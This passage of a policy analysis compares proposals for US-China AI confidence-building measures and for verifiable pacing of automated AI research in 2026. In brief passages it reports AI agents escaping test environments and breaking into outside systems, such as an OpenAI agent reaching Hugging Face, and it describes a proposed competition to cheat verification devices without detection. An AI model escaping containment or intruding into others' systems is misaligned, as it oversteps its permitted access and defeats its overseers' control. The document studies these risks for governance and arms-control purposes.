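### Five menus

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, six months before Biden and Xi made their pledge about nuclear weapons. When Camp and Bachman wrote *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) for Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear security laboratory, the second Trump administration hadn't yet said whether it would continue the talks. Bucknall and colleagues (2025) asked which areas of safety research rivals could work on together.

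Interest revived in April 2026, when the AI company Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown vulnerabilities in software and that it wouldn't release the model publicly. In May, Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to start a new government dialogue, and more catalogs followed. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) wrote *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* looked at which agencies on each side could carry out an agreement. A Chinese catalog, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), came from Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing.

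| Menu | Main measures | Limits | Verification | What has to wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camp and Bachman | Official talks on military AI; AI at a leaders' summit; unofficial talks with more technical experts; work with Britain and Japan | None specified | None | Nothing; work with allies is the fallback if cooperation with China fails |
| Bucknall and colleagues | Joint research on verification; shared protocols | None | Research only | No timetable, but a warning about sensitive evaluations |
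| MacCarthy and Schonander | Exchange of methods for testing, red-teaming and reducing risks | Discussed but not proposed | None | Red lines and release restrictions, until there is more trust |
| Asia Society | Technical channels on evaluation; political oversight; narrow CBMs on cyber and biological risks | None | Mentioned only as a source of concern | Self-improving AI and loss of control, except in the most optimistic case |
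| Xiao | Emergency contact points; incident reporting; evaluation methods; provenance and watermarking | Voluntary lists of unacceptable cyber activities | None | Formal crisis mechanisms, until the dialogue matures |

Nearly everything here is rated "proposed in general terms". Camp and Bachman mention a training limit in their introduction, where they cite the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in the training of advanced AI. They cite it only as evidence that people feared an arms race, and none of their four options includes a training limit. They recommend Sandia's Cooperative Monitoring Center as an organizer of unofficial talks, not as a monitor of AI.

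### Sharing test methods without sharing models

The 2026 catalogs overlap most on evaluations. MacCarthy and Schonander propose that experts from both governments exchange their methods for testing and red-teaming models before release. The experts would start with three risks: cyberattacks; help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons; and errors that could cause catastrophic harm to critical infrastructure. They would also compare ways to reduce these risks, such as techniques for keeping a model inside a closed environment.

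Xiao suggests a joint technical working group on much the same topics. The group could also discuss what tests each country expects before a release, how to classify risks, and what counts as a responsible release. She also says researchers need places to meet, perhaps in third countries, where taking part won't make it harder for them to travel later.

None of the three 2026 catalogs proposes that either country let the other test its unreleased models. According to the Asia Society, Chinese researchers have argued that a meaningful safety assessment requires access to the system. In Washington, that argument can easily sound like a demand for sensitive American technology. MacCarthy and Schonander would keep access off the agenda. Anthropic had already refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Mythos, and in June the US government ordered the company to restrict foreign access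 to its newest models.

The two sides would mostly exchange descriptions of tests. A good description can help the other side test its own models better, which is of some use if both countries fear the same accident. But it doesn't let anyone confirm how a particular model performed, so these exchanges are cooperation measures, not verification.

### A test for safe cooperation

Bucknall and colleagues offered a way to decide which research rivals can safely share. For each area, governments would ask whether working together could:

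- advance dangerous capabilities, including the rival's;
- reveal sensitive information;
- give the rival an opportunity to do harm.

For example, a shared software tool might fail on the last point if one side could hide a flaw in it. The answers differ so much between areas that a general policy of sharing or withholding "AI safety research" would make little sense.

Evaluations of the most dangerous abilities do badly on this test because they can leak sensitive information, and a rival could use them to measure its progress toward a weapon. Bucknall and colleagues viewed shared protocols and research on verification more favorably, concluding that both may be suitable for cooperation.

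The judgment about verification is plausible. A device that shows what a chip has computed doesn't make any model more capable. Both sides also have to trust the device, which will probably be easier if each side's engineers helped design it and tried to break it. Some danger of leaks remains, because engineers who look for ways to cheat a secure chip learn its weaknesses, and a government might keep the most useful ones secret.

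The three 2026 catalogs nevertheless include evaluations but leave out verification research, which the proposals for pacing AI development cover. Joint verification research wouldn't by itself let either government check on the other, but a government could take part without accepting limits or making other promises about chips or training.

Evaluation exchanges in which experts discuss how to run a test and report the results would be close to the shared protocols that Bucknall and colleagues favored. The problems above would arise if the experts handed over the tasks used to find out whether a model can help build a weapon. MacCarthy and Schonander's "testing protocols" sound like the safer kind of exchange, although red-teaming methods for cyberattacks could be quite useful to an attacker.

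### Limits that have to wait for trust

Other experts did want the talks to cover limits on AI. MacCarthy and Schonander quote Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, who wanted safety agreements that would probably place some constraints on China's AI development and modest ones on American capabilities. The industry analyst Paul Triolo suggested that the governments define red lines for AI in areas including cyber operations, biosecurity and military escalation.

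MacCarthy and Schonander think both ideas go too far. In their view, red lines and release restrictions might enter the dialogue eventually, but only after gradual confidence-building has restored "a minimum level of trust". They don't explain how anyone would know when trust had reached that level. They also write that the parties shouldn't aim at a treaty or even at shared norms, so it is unclear how the dialogue would produce a red line.

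The voluntary Helsinki measures had done little to reassure anyone by the early 1980s, and in 1986 the same states responded by adding inspections. Europe's experience therefore doesn't suggest that trust has to come before inspections.

In the meantime, MacCarthy and Schonander recommend "parallel" action, an idea they take from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Each government would adopt the safety measures it considered wise and tell the other about them, without making its own measures conditional on the other's. Their model is the 2024 pledge on nuclear weapons. In their account, each government already wanted humans to control its nuclear weapons, so the two sides only had to negotiate when and where to say so.

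Parallel action needs no verification, because neither side relies on the other to do anything. This is an advantage for measures a government would want whatever its rival did. Training limits are harder to achieve this way. Suppose each government would rather slow down together than race, but would rather race than slow down alone. Neither would then slow down without some assurance that the other would too, and an exchange of views provides very little. For governments with these preferences, ruling out conditional promises also rules out training limits. MacCarthy and Schonander would allow talks on international regulation, but in a separate forum.

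Xiao comes closer to proposing a limit now. She suggests that the two governments identify protected categories of critical infrastructure and explore voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable AI-enabled cyber activities. Under the wording rule, such a list is a constraint. But it would limit only what states do with AI, so a country could comply fully and still train models of any size. Compliance would also be hard to verify, since the victim of a cyberattack may not know who launched it, let alone whether the attacker used AI.

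As political conditions for progress, she wants both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a meeting, and to stop describing every development in AI as part of their rivalry. She also wants to build crisis communication gradually, starting with a designated contact point in each relevant agency.

### Who could speak for each government

According to the Asia Society, a different obstacle remains even if leaders want to cooperate. Neither country has an institution that can test a frontier model, decide whether it is too dangerous and commit the government to act. Few people have both the expertise to evaluate a model and the authority to act. Xiao describes the same "expertise-authority gap".

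The main US testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. It evaluates models under voluntary arrangements with companies and can't block a release. A June 2026 executive order set up classified tests of models' cyber abilities and encouraged developers to give the government up to 30 days of access before release, but this is voluntary too. China has no direct equivalent of CAISI. The China AI Safety and Development Association is a network of existing institutions, several of which test models, but the network itself doesn't.

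This matters for any limit that depends on what a model can do. If the two governments agreed to hold back models above some level of danger, each would need an agency that could measure how dangerous a model is and enforce the limit at home. Limits on compute would require less expertise about models, but the Asia Society doesn't discuss them as an alternative.

The Asia Society predicts a process of at least one to two years that might produce technical channels, political oversight and a few narrow CBMs. It expects cybersecurity and biosecurity to come first because both sides already recognize those risks. But it also describes cybersecurity as particularly sensitive because of Chinese operations against American infrastructure and long-standing complaints about theft. Risks from biological and nuclear weapons may be easier to start with, since neither government wants other countries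 or groups to acquire such weapons.

The two American catalogs give different accounts of what went wrong in Geneva in 2024. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion drifted to politics and trade. The Asia Society says the American delegates were also generalists, drawn from the National Security Council and the State Department, who lacked the technical capacity or authority that the subject required. On either account, the remedy is to send both people who understand the models and people who can make decisions.

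### The September 2026 agreement

Economic officials led the new dialogue when it began. On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng at JPMorgan Chase's New York offices. Lim and Kok (2026) reported in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that American officials proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. China's Commerce Ministry described the AI talks as the first under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

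This arrangement has an advantage because Bessent had the president's authority to lead the trade negotiations. But the Asia Society pointed out that the Treasury has little history of working on AI and that Bessent's staff is small. MacCarthy and Schonander also wanted to keep export controls out of the AI talks, which may be difficult when the same two people also handle trade disputes.

Xi's state visit to Washington followed later that week. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, wrote for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American nonprofit, that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. They called for "a habit of talking". A few hours later, the White House announced roughly that, and China published a matching text the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both:

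| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | Exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Second measure | A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | A bilateral communication channel for AI incidents |

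The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, not the smarter-than-human AI that Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would ban. The White House said both leaders had agreed on the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese text still says "AI".

The texts don't specify what counts as an incident, which offices will run the channel or how quickly a government should report. The channel would therefore score only "proposed in general terms", even though two governments have agreed to it. Defining an incident could be difficult, as it was for the 2023 workshop. Lonergan notes that China considers AI's risks to the regime and the Communist Party as well as to international security. The two governments may therefore disagree about which events deserve a warning. It is also unclear whether the channel is for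 crises, like the hotlines in the 2023 catalog, or for routine reports of failures.

A case Xiao mentions shows why a warning might help. During a test, an OpenAI agent reportedly escaped into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and an open-source Chinese model helped contain it. If a similar agent entered the network of a Chinese power company, Chinese analysts would see an intrusion from an American laboratory and might have only hours to decide whether it was an attack. A call from Washington would give them another explanation, that the agent had escaped.

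They would still have to believe it, since a government that had launched a real attack could make the same call. Evidence such as the agent's logs would make the caller more convincing, but neither text requires any. This is one practical consequence of the agreement's limits, since Lonergan observes that it restrains neither side and has no means of verification. Bessent described the aim as moving "from opaque to more transparency", but a warning that nobody can check adds only a little transparency.

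### What happened in November

By early December, neither government appeared to have announced that the November exchange had taken place or what it had produced. On 11 November, the Russian state news agency Sputnik quoted Bessent in *美财政部长：美国和中国启动新一轮人工智能对话* (2026) as saying that the United States had begun work on a new round of AI dialogue with China, and that the two governments were building a direct channel for warnings about serious incidents. His remarks could mean that talks had begun or only that officials were preparing them.

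On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centers. Xiao had advised against this kind of timing. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reported a warm meeting that left the disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved.

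The Chinese state news agency's account of the meeting, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (edited by Xiong for Guangming Online, 2026), doesn't mention the AI dialogue or the incident channel. It says that Xi called for more communication about AI's security risks and for AI to remain under human control. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri's Caixin essay about what the dialogue should cover next, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still gave November as the date of the next round.

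Bessent said that Trump and Xi agreed at the Shenzhen meeting that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He considered the agreement a major achievement.

If Bessent's account is right, the two leaders have agreed to a constraint much broader than the 2024 pledge on nuclear weapons. But in the Chinese account, Xi spoke only about human control of AI in general. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the agreement would work. An officer who approves a list of targets after a few seconds is in some sense "involved". The agreement also appears to have no verification.

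The pledge resembles the launch pledge in the 2021 catalog, and it fits MacCarthy and Schonander's parallel approach because each government can make it for its own reasons. It also does not restrict AI development. In the same interview, Bessent said that American laboratories needed to keep their technological lead because it was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models. He saw no conflict between that competition and human involvement in military decisions.

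### What the governments took up and what they left

| Measure | 2025–2026 menus that include it | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Regular official talks | Camp and Bachman, MacCarthy and Schonander, Asia Society, Xiao | Agreed; no announced result from November |
| Incident channel | Xiao; MacCarthy and Schonander suggest contact about urgent developments | Agreed; under construction |
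| Limits on the use of AI | Xiao, for cyber activities | Human involvement in major military actions, according to Bessent |
| Sharing evaluation and red-teaming methods | MacCarthy and Schonander, Xiao; Asia Society for evaluation | Not in the September texts |
| Provenance and watermarking | Xiao | Not in the September texts |
| Research on verification | Bucknall and colleagues | Not in the September texts |
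| Compute declarations and training limits | None | Not in the September texts |

The governments could still discuss any of these measures, since "risks and benefits" covers almost everything. In May, Bessent had spoken of a protocol on best practices to keep AI models away from non-state actors. Such a protocol would fit easily into the dialogue, and both governments have an interest in it.

In his essay, Abiri calls the September agreement a good first step but points out that reporting an incident helps only after something has gone wrong. He wants the two countries to take up the more demanding topic of what developers must do before they release a powerful system. Such talks could soon lead to the release restrictions that MacCarthy and Schonander wanted to postpone, and Abiri acknowledges that current American policy is an obstacle.

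## The 2026 proposals to pace automated AI research

In an open letter of 28 July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*, employees of the leading AI companies asked Washington to pursue international work on ways to slow automated AI research. More than 1,300 people signed it. The request was more ambitious than the AI dialogue and incident channel that the United States and China announced two months later.

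Some of the proposals that followed deal with limits and verification much more directly than the catalogs for US–China talks. But they mostly recommend preparing for an agreement that the world might need later. None sets a specific limit or calls for the US and Chinese governments to declare their chips to each other.

### What the employees asked for

In automated AI research, AI systems do the work of developing better AI, such as writing code and choosing experiments. This would become recursive self-improvement if the systems could build their own successors without people. The signatories warned that automated research might make AI more capable faster than people can learn to understand or control it. Society might then need more time, but competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone.

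The letter calls on the US government to back international work on the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It doesn't call for anyone to slow down yet. It has no speed limit, no trigger for slowing down and no method for checking that rivals comply. It also doesn't mention China.

The AI blogger Zvi argued in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that this restraint made it possible for so many people to sign. The signatories' statements vary a lot. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world may soon want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban, while a colleague who also signed opposed stopping. Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, didn't know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary but thought it negligent not to have a plan, which could start with just the United States and China.

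The letter's signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. According to a rough count that Zvi quotes, about 10% of Anthropic's staff signed, as did 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, organized the letter, according to Notebookcheck.

### How the Institute for Progress defines pacing

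The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, responded in August with *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* It found good evidence that AI was taking over more research tasks, but less evidence that this was speeding up AI progress overall. It also considered "pacing" a vague term and proposed a more precise version:

1. Governments and companies decide in advance which kinds of automated research would pose severe risks, and set thresholds for them.
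2. If a developer crosses a threshold, incentives steer its chips and researchers away from that work. They go instead to spreading the AI that already exists, or to making AI and society safer.

IFP offers two possible thresholds, only as illustrations. One is an AI system finding an efficient way to break a widely used form of encryption. The other is a series of incidents in which misbehaving AI causes a certain amount of harm.

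AI could still improve much faster under this scheme than it does today. IFP mainly wants to prevent jumps in hacking ability like Claude Mythos's from happening every week or every day. It doesn't think automation already justifies such measures, and it doesn't recommend that anyone commit to them. Training limits therefore score "discussed but not proposed".

### Recommendations 22 and 23

IFP makes 23 recommendations, and the last two concern other countries. Recommendation 22 is for the US government to raise two topics in its AI dialogue with China:

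- **Guidelines.** The two countries would develop and harmonize guidelines for managing the risks of automated AI research. In a separate recommendation, IFP wants CAISI, the US testing body, to draft American guidelines. These would cover risk thresholds, what to do when a system crosses one, how much human oversight to require, and how to divide resources between making AI more capable and making it safer.
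- **Verification.** The two countries would start discussing which verification technologies they would use, and whether they would check each other directly or rely on a third party. Each would use the answers to guide its own research.

IFP's precedent for joint guidelines is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which American and Chinese companies signed at a summit in Seoul in 2024. The precedent is fairly weak, since companies rather than governments signed the commitments.

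The verification talks would fill a gap in the catalogs. Engineers can't easily build tools for an agreement without knowing what it would forbid or what the other side would let into its data centers. The talks could provide some of that information without requiring either side to admit an inspector or reveal where its chips are.

In Recommendation 23, IFP proposes that countries with national AI institutes work together on guidelines and on the technical capacity for verification. Ten governments, including the United States, Britain, Japan and the European Union, already belong to a network of such institutes. IFP wants the network to cooperate with other countries that have similar institutes, such as China, and then take the results to larger international groups.

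IFP argues for involving more countries because developers elsewhere will eventually build advanced systems too, and because both American and Chinese companies use chips in third countries. For example, the White House says that the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained its Kimi K3 model on Nvidia chips in Thailand. But Thailand isn't in the network, so an agreement among the members' institutes could miss the data centers that IFP is worried about. China's place is also uncertain because, as the Asia Society noted, it has no direct equivalent of CAISI.

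Recommendation 22 names a forum and a time to start, but neither recommendation specifies who would write the guidelines or when they would be ready. Both score "proposed in general terms".

### Building the tools and trying to cheat them

IFP's plans for domestic verification research are much more detailed. It says barely 50 people in the world work on technical AI verification. It wants CAISI and industry to lead a consortium that would fund research teams, lend them AI hardware and build a pilot data center whose work outsiders could verify. Two government research agencies would run their own programs. Intelligence agencies would look for undeclared data centers, and would probably have to do much of the work of checking compliance if governments reached a deal before the verification tools were ready.

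The consortium would also hold a competition in breaking rules and detecting violations. Each team would get a small cluster of AI chips, and the teams would agree on mock rules, such as that they may run existing models but not train new ones. Teams could win prizes by breaking the rules without getting caught, or by proving that another team had broken them. This would help address one of the main weaknesses of existing research, which is that many verification devices have never been tested against a determined opponent. IFP acknowledges that no competition could fully reproduce what a national intelligence service would try.

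Some rules may be impossible to verify even in principle. IFP gives the example of a rule that lets developers use reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, only to make models safer. This is a serious problem for IFP's own pacing proposal, which depends on moving resources from dangerous research to safety research. A power meter may show whether chips are training or running a model, but not the purpose of the research. And because an automated AI researcher is a running model, a ban on training alone would not stop it from designing the next model. Without better verification, IFP warns, pacing automated AI research could become "a euphemism for pausing it".

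IFP writes that other governments would ideally take part in the research, or at least be able to observe it, as a confidence-building measure. But it favors starting quickly over getting international support. Starting quickly could save a year at the beginning and lose it later if China distrusted the results. The joint research that Bucknall and colleagues suggested might avoid this problem.

IFP also recommends a US registry of chip sales. This isn't a compute declaration, because the US wouldn't have to share the registry with other countries. IFP notes that verification works only if the other side has reported all its large data centers, but doesn't recommend that governments exchange such reports. Compute declarations therefore score "discussed but not proposed".

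### Would publishing technical information help China?

IFP's first recommendation is for AI companies to publish more about automated research. It lists five kinds of information:

- AI's general capabilities, and how they grow with computing power and data;
- AI's skill at research tasks such as coding and choosing experiments;
- how far each company has automated its own research, including how it divides its computing power among tasks;
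- how companies manage the risks, and what incidents they have had;
- the documents that describe how a company wants its models to behave.

Companies would publish the first three kinds voluntarily, while Congress would require some disclosure of the other two. IFP sees this partly as a return to earlier practice. In 2020, for instance, OpenAI published details of GPT-3's design and training that companies now usually keep secret.

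Chinese companies could learn from the published information. IFP argues that leading companies in both countries probably already understand the general technical trends, so publishing them is unlikely to change the balance between the two. Governments and independent researchers know much less and would gain more. For information about a particular company, IFP argues that the public interest outweighs commercial secrecy, but it would let companies withhold recent breakthroughs that foreign competitors don't know about.

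The argument is plausible for broad trends, but IFP doesn't provide evidence of what Chinese companies know. Its list includes the best way to divide computing power among different kinds of training, which developers may discover only through expensive experiments. IFP estimates that the United States has about ten times as much AI computing power as China, so American companies have probably run more of those experiments. Companies could withhold the results under the exception for breakthroughs, but those results might be the clearest warning that AI research was about to accelerate.

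China might not find the package very reassuring either. Besides more openness, IFP recommends more spying on Chinese AI companies and tighter export controls, which it thinks could raise the American advantage in computing power to well over a hundredfold. It argues that a longer lead would give the United States more time to manage risks and more leverage in negotiations.

### Five deliverables without verification

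In September, shortly before the US–China dialogue began, a left-leaning Washington think tank published a shorter list. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) proposed that the two countries:

1. set up an "AI red phone" for urgent safety concerns;
2. define the kind of "genuine security threat" that would require them to pace AI;
3. create a working group on how each side uses testing and restrictions, and set a date for its next meeting;
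4. declare that both will publish their latest research on aligning and controlling AI;
5. issue a joint presidential statement about losing control of AI, with a commitment to discuss pacing.

The phrase "genuine security threat" came from a Chinese state television post about what China wanted from the talks. Using it was sensible because a threshold both governments helped define is more likely to succeed than one Washington drafts alone. The Center also wanted American officials to begin with a technical briefing on how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and to take questions from the Chinese side.

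The list has no verification scheme and includes pacing only as a subject for discussion. On the four-point scale, all five items are rated "proposed in general terms", while training limits and verification are rated "discussed but not proposed". The governments agreed on an incident channel in September, but their texts don't mention pacing.

IFP proposes publishing measurements of AI progress, and the Center for American Progress proposes publishing methods for keeping AI under control. The Center argues that these methods give no country a lasting competitive advantage, and that America might benefit from publishing them even if China published nothing, because Chinese models would become safer. But the methods may also make AI more capable, an objection that also applies to the 2023 catalog's case for sharing safety research. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) writes that progress on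 alignment and monitoring has generally been closely tied to overall AI progress.

### Amodo's case for verification technology

The most concrete examples of what inspectors might check come from a company that builds the equipment. Amodo, in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, suggests three claims that a developer might have to prove:

- its chips are only running models, not training them;
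- the model it uses for internal AI research is one that has passed certain evaluations;
- a training run is following the code and data that the parties agreed on.

The claim about internal models fits automated research best. AI systems could continue to do research only if they had passed the tests, so a developer couldn't secretly hand the work to a more dangerous model. The claim's value would depend on those tests, and the most capable models are the hardest to evaluate.

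Amodo is testing a system on a rack of Nvidia chips that repeats some of a data center's calculations to check them. Another company, Lucid Computing, runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat verification devices and publishes the failures as well as the successes. Amodo says it needs companies and governments to decide which claims matter most, because some tools can check only one kind of claim.

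Amodo is a hardware engineering firm and would benefit if governments spent more on such tools. Its argument may still be right, but its optimism is weaker evidence than the test site's results would be. Lucid also has an interest in IFP's plans, because it is helping to develop the idea of the cheating competition. So few people work in the field that governments will have trouble finding experts who have no stake in the answer.

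### What Anthropic and OpenAI said

In June, before the employees' letter, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argued that the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier AI development. The company promised to help create ways for developers to verify that others had slowed down. It expected to slow or pause its own development if such methods existed and other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

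On 31 August, after its models had broken into outside systems, Anthropic called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing as soon as possible" in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. This goes further than the letter's request, which is only for the tools. Anthropic didn't describe the mechanism but promised to say more in the coming weeks about how it would contribute. It also paused some training for several weeks (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*).

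OpenAI's leaders proposed in June that an international organization be able to slow frontier development when necessary, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*. When the company endorsed the letter in July, it hoped to contribute to US-led work on the tools.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced in August that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold. The company made this decision alone, and its announcement describes no way for rivals to check the pause.

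Pachocki went further in his September essay, writing that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He wants mandatory safety standards for continued development, which auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce. In a catalog, that would count as a training limit "proposed in general terms". But he also explained that OpenAI directs its research toward recursive self-improvement because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier. The employees had described the same competitive pressure.

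### Research, readiness and use

Calls for verification or "verifiable" pacing in these texts can refer to research, readiness, or use. Research produces and tests methods of checking. Readiness means that the equipment works in real data centers, trained people can operate it, and each side knows what the other would accept. Use requires an agreement with rules to check.

| Text | Research | Readiness | Use in an agreement |
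|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter | International work on "tools", without naming verification | Implied by the wish for an option to slow down | Not proposed |
| IFP | Grants, prizes, test hardware | Pilot data center; talks with China; work among AI institutes | A future possibility |
| Center for American Progress | Not proposed | Not proposed | Not proposed |
| Amodo | Already under way | Pilot systems | Example claims, but no agreement |
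| Anthropic | Promises to take part | Promises to help build the systems | Would slow down if others verifiably did |
| OpenAI and Pachocki | Hopes to contribute to tools | No specific plan | Enforced safety standards, without a procedure |

A government can research verification methods alone, but it can't be fully ready to use them without learning what its rival will accept, and it can't use them on a rival that hasn't agreed to them. This comparison counts only the use of these methods as a verification measure, because a prototype in an American laboratory doesn't check anything China has declared. IFP's research program easily scores "proposed with a procedure", but its treatment of verifying an actual agreement scores "discussed but not proposed".

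### Does pacing reward cheating?

On 8 September, Treasury Secretary Bessent rejected a pause because, he said, "the Chinese won't pause". Lawfare describes a similar problem among companies, each of which may believe that it is more careful than its competitors and conclude that it should keep going. Tens of thousands of people signed the 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause, but no lab stopped training, since none could be confident that the others would follow.

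Automated research increases the advantage a developer can gain by secretly breaking an agreement to pause. If two developers agree to stop for six months and one secretly continues, it gains six months of research, or more if its AI is speeding up the work. Inspectors who discover this near the end of the pause may be too late. Anthropic says that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and that whoever continues could inherit the lead. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) calls Anthropic's idea an extremely complex process of arms control.

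IFP proposes developing verification first and extending the American lead. It estimates that lead at about eight months and thinks better policies could, at best, extend it to more than two years. A longer lead would make Chinese cheating less dangerous to the United States, but would not protect China from American cheating.

The Center for American Progress replies that the two governments need a shared interest, not trust. The Chinese Communist Party might fear that a rogue AI could cause chaos and threaten its rule. But the Center thinks the party probably believes it has its own labs under control and worries more about American ones. If so, Beijing has much more reason to want American companies to slow down than to slow its own.

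The risk of cheating is therefore a serious objection to an agreement that nobody can verify, but a weak objection to research or readiness. Neither requires anyone to slow down, and a country that refuses to help gains no head start.

### Preparation without commitment

Companies can also support preparation indefinitely without giving anything up. Gizmodo complained that hedged statements like Anthropic's let companies pose as champions of safety without taking much initiative. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought the letter understated the danger. Steven Adler, a cofounder of Guidelight, which helped organize the letter, told Nolan that the companies' pauses were a good first step but that the world needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than ad hoc decisions.

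Jack Clark, an Anthropic cofounder who signed the letter, argues for preparation in *Import AI 468* (Clark, 2026) by comparing AI development to a car with an accelerator but no brake. He says IFP's proposals add some of the missing parts. Anthropic notes that earlier verification systems took decades to build, so governments that wait for an emergency may have no good way to slow down together. IFP adds that planning for a sudden jump in capabilities would be useful even if nobody later followed the plan exactly.

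These are good reasons to start now, but they address only governments' current inability to verify a slowdown. They don't show that any government or company would agree to one once verification was possible. IFP's guidelines would help somewhat by setting thresholds in advance, making it more obvious if a developer crossed one and carried on. Anthropic recognizes that a credible pause needs rules for when it starts, when it ends and who decides, but its own conditional promise to slow down includes none of them.

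## Which measures recur, and why

Evaluation sharing appears in every group of catalogs from 2021 to 2026. Hotlines and incident sharing appear in most groups, while red-teaming and provenance appear less often. No catalog in the comparison proposes a compute declaration or a training limit. Every group mentions verification, but none proposes using it to check a rival.

The recurring measures mostly need few resources, many have older precedents, and the people who proposed them often knew one another's work. Their popularity is therefore weak evidence that they would reduce mistrust. Similar measures for biology, navies and cybersecurity have a mixed record.

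### The scores side by side

In the table, "General" means "proposed in general terms", "Discussed" means "discussed but not proposed", and an asterisk marks a doubtful score.

| Measure | 2021 military catalog | 2023 OpenAI and Berkeley | 2024 UNIDIR | 2025–26 US–China menus | 2026 pacing proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident sharing | General* | General | Discussed* | General | General* |
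| Hotlines | General* | General | Absent | General | General |
| Evaluation sharing | General | General | General | General | General |
| Red-teaming | Absent | General | Discussed | General | Absent* |
| Provenance | Absent | General | Absent | General | Absent |
| Compute declarations | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Discussed |
| Training limits | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent* | Discussed |
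| Verification | Discussed | Discussed* | Discussed | Discussed* | Discussed* |

The last two columns each combine several documents: five menus for US–China talks in one, and the pacing proposals from the Institute for Progress (IFP) and the Center for American Progress in the other. Each cell shows the highest score among those documents, so these columns look fuller than a column for a single catalog would. For example, Camp and Bachman's four options are all forums or partners for talks, and include none of the eight measures.

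No cell has the top score, "proposed with a procedure". Governments have run hotlines for more than sixty years, yet none of these catalogs specifies who would answer one for AI and how quickly.

### The doubtful scores

The 2021 score for incident sharing is generous. Horowitz and Scharre's autonomous incidents agreement wouldn't necessarily require states to report afterwards what had gone wrong. They also mention the hotline only in parentheses, as a possible part of that agreement.

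The 2024 score may be too harsh. Puscas wrote that states could begin with a single-purpose measure such as a database of incidents, but her ten suggestions didn't include one. UNIDIR's 2025 road map listed incident reporting separately, so it would score "General". IFP's incident reports would go to the American public rather than to a rival government, though a rival could read them.

IFP's competition to defeat verification devices resembles red-teaming, but the teams would attack the devices, not an AI model. On training limits, Camp and Bachman mention the 2023 letter calling for a pause, and MacCarthy and Schonander discuss limits on AI development without specifying training. A more lenient reader could score either one "Discussed".

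Scores for verification depend the most on how the measure is defined. The 2023 catalog suggests that provenance tools could help states check whether others' AI systems follow agreed rules, but this works only if the other state cooperates by leaving the provenance marks in place. If verification included the research and talks proposed by Bucknall and colleagues and by IFP, the last two scores would rise to "General".

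### One name, several measures

Measures that share the label "hotline" can differ greatly. The 1963 hotline linked two heads of government. In 2021, Horowitz and Scharre envisioned a line between militaries whose autonomous ships or aircraft had clashed. Xiao suggested a contact point in each relevant agency, while the Center for American Progress wanted a "red phone" for urgent AI safety concerns.

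These lines would need different people. If an AI agent from an American company breaks into a Chinese power network, a president can promise that nobody ordered an attack, but probably can't explain which systems the agent reached or how to shut it out. An engineer could explain that but may not have permission to share the company's logs. UN cyber experts responded to this problem by recommending contact points at the policy, diplomatic and technical levels, as Puscas's survey of existing measures shows.

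"Sharing evaluations" is even more ambiguous. It has at least four meanings:

| What one side shares | Where the idea appears | What the other side gains |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | 2021 catalog; MacCarthy and Schonander | Better ways to test its own models |
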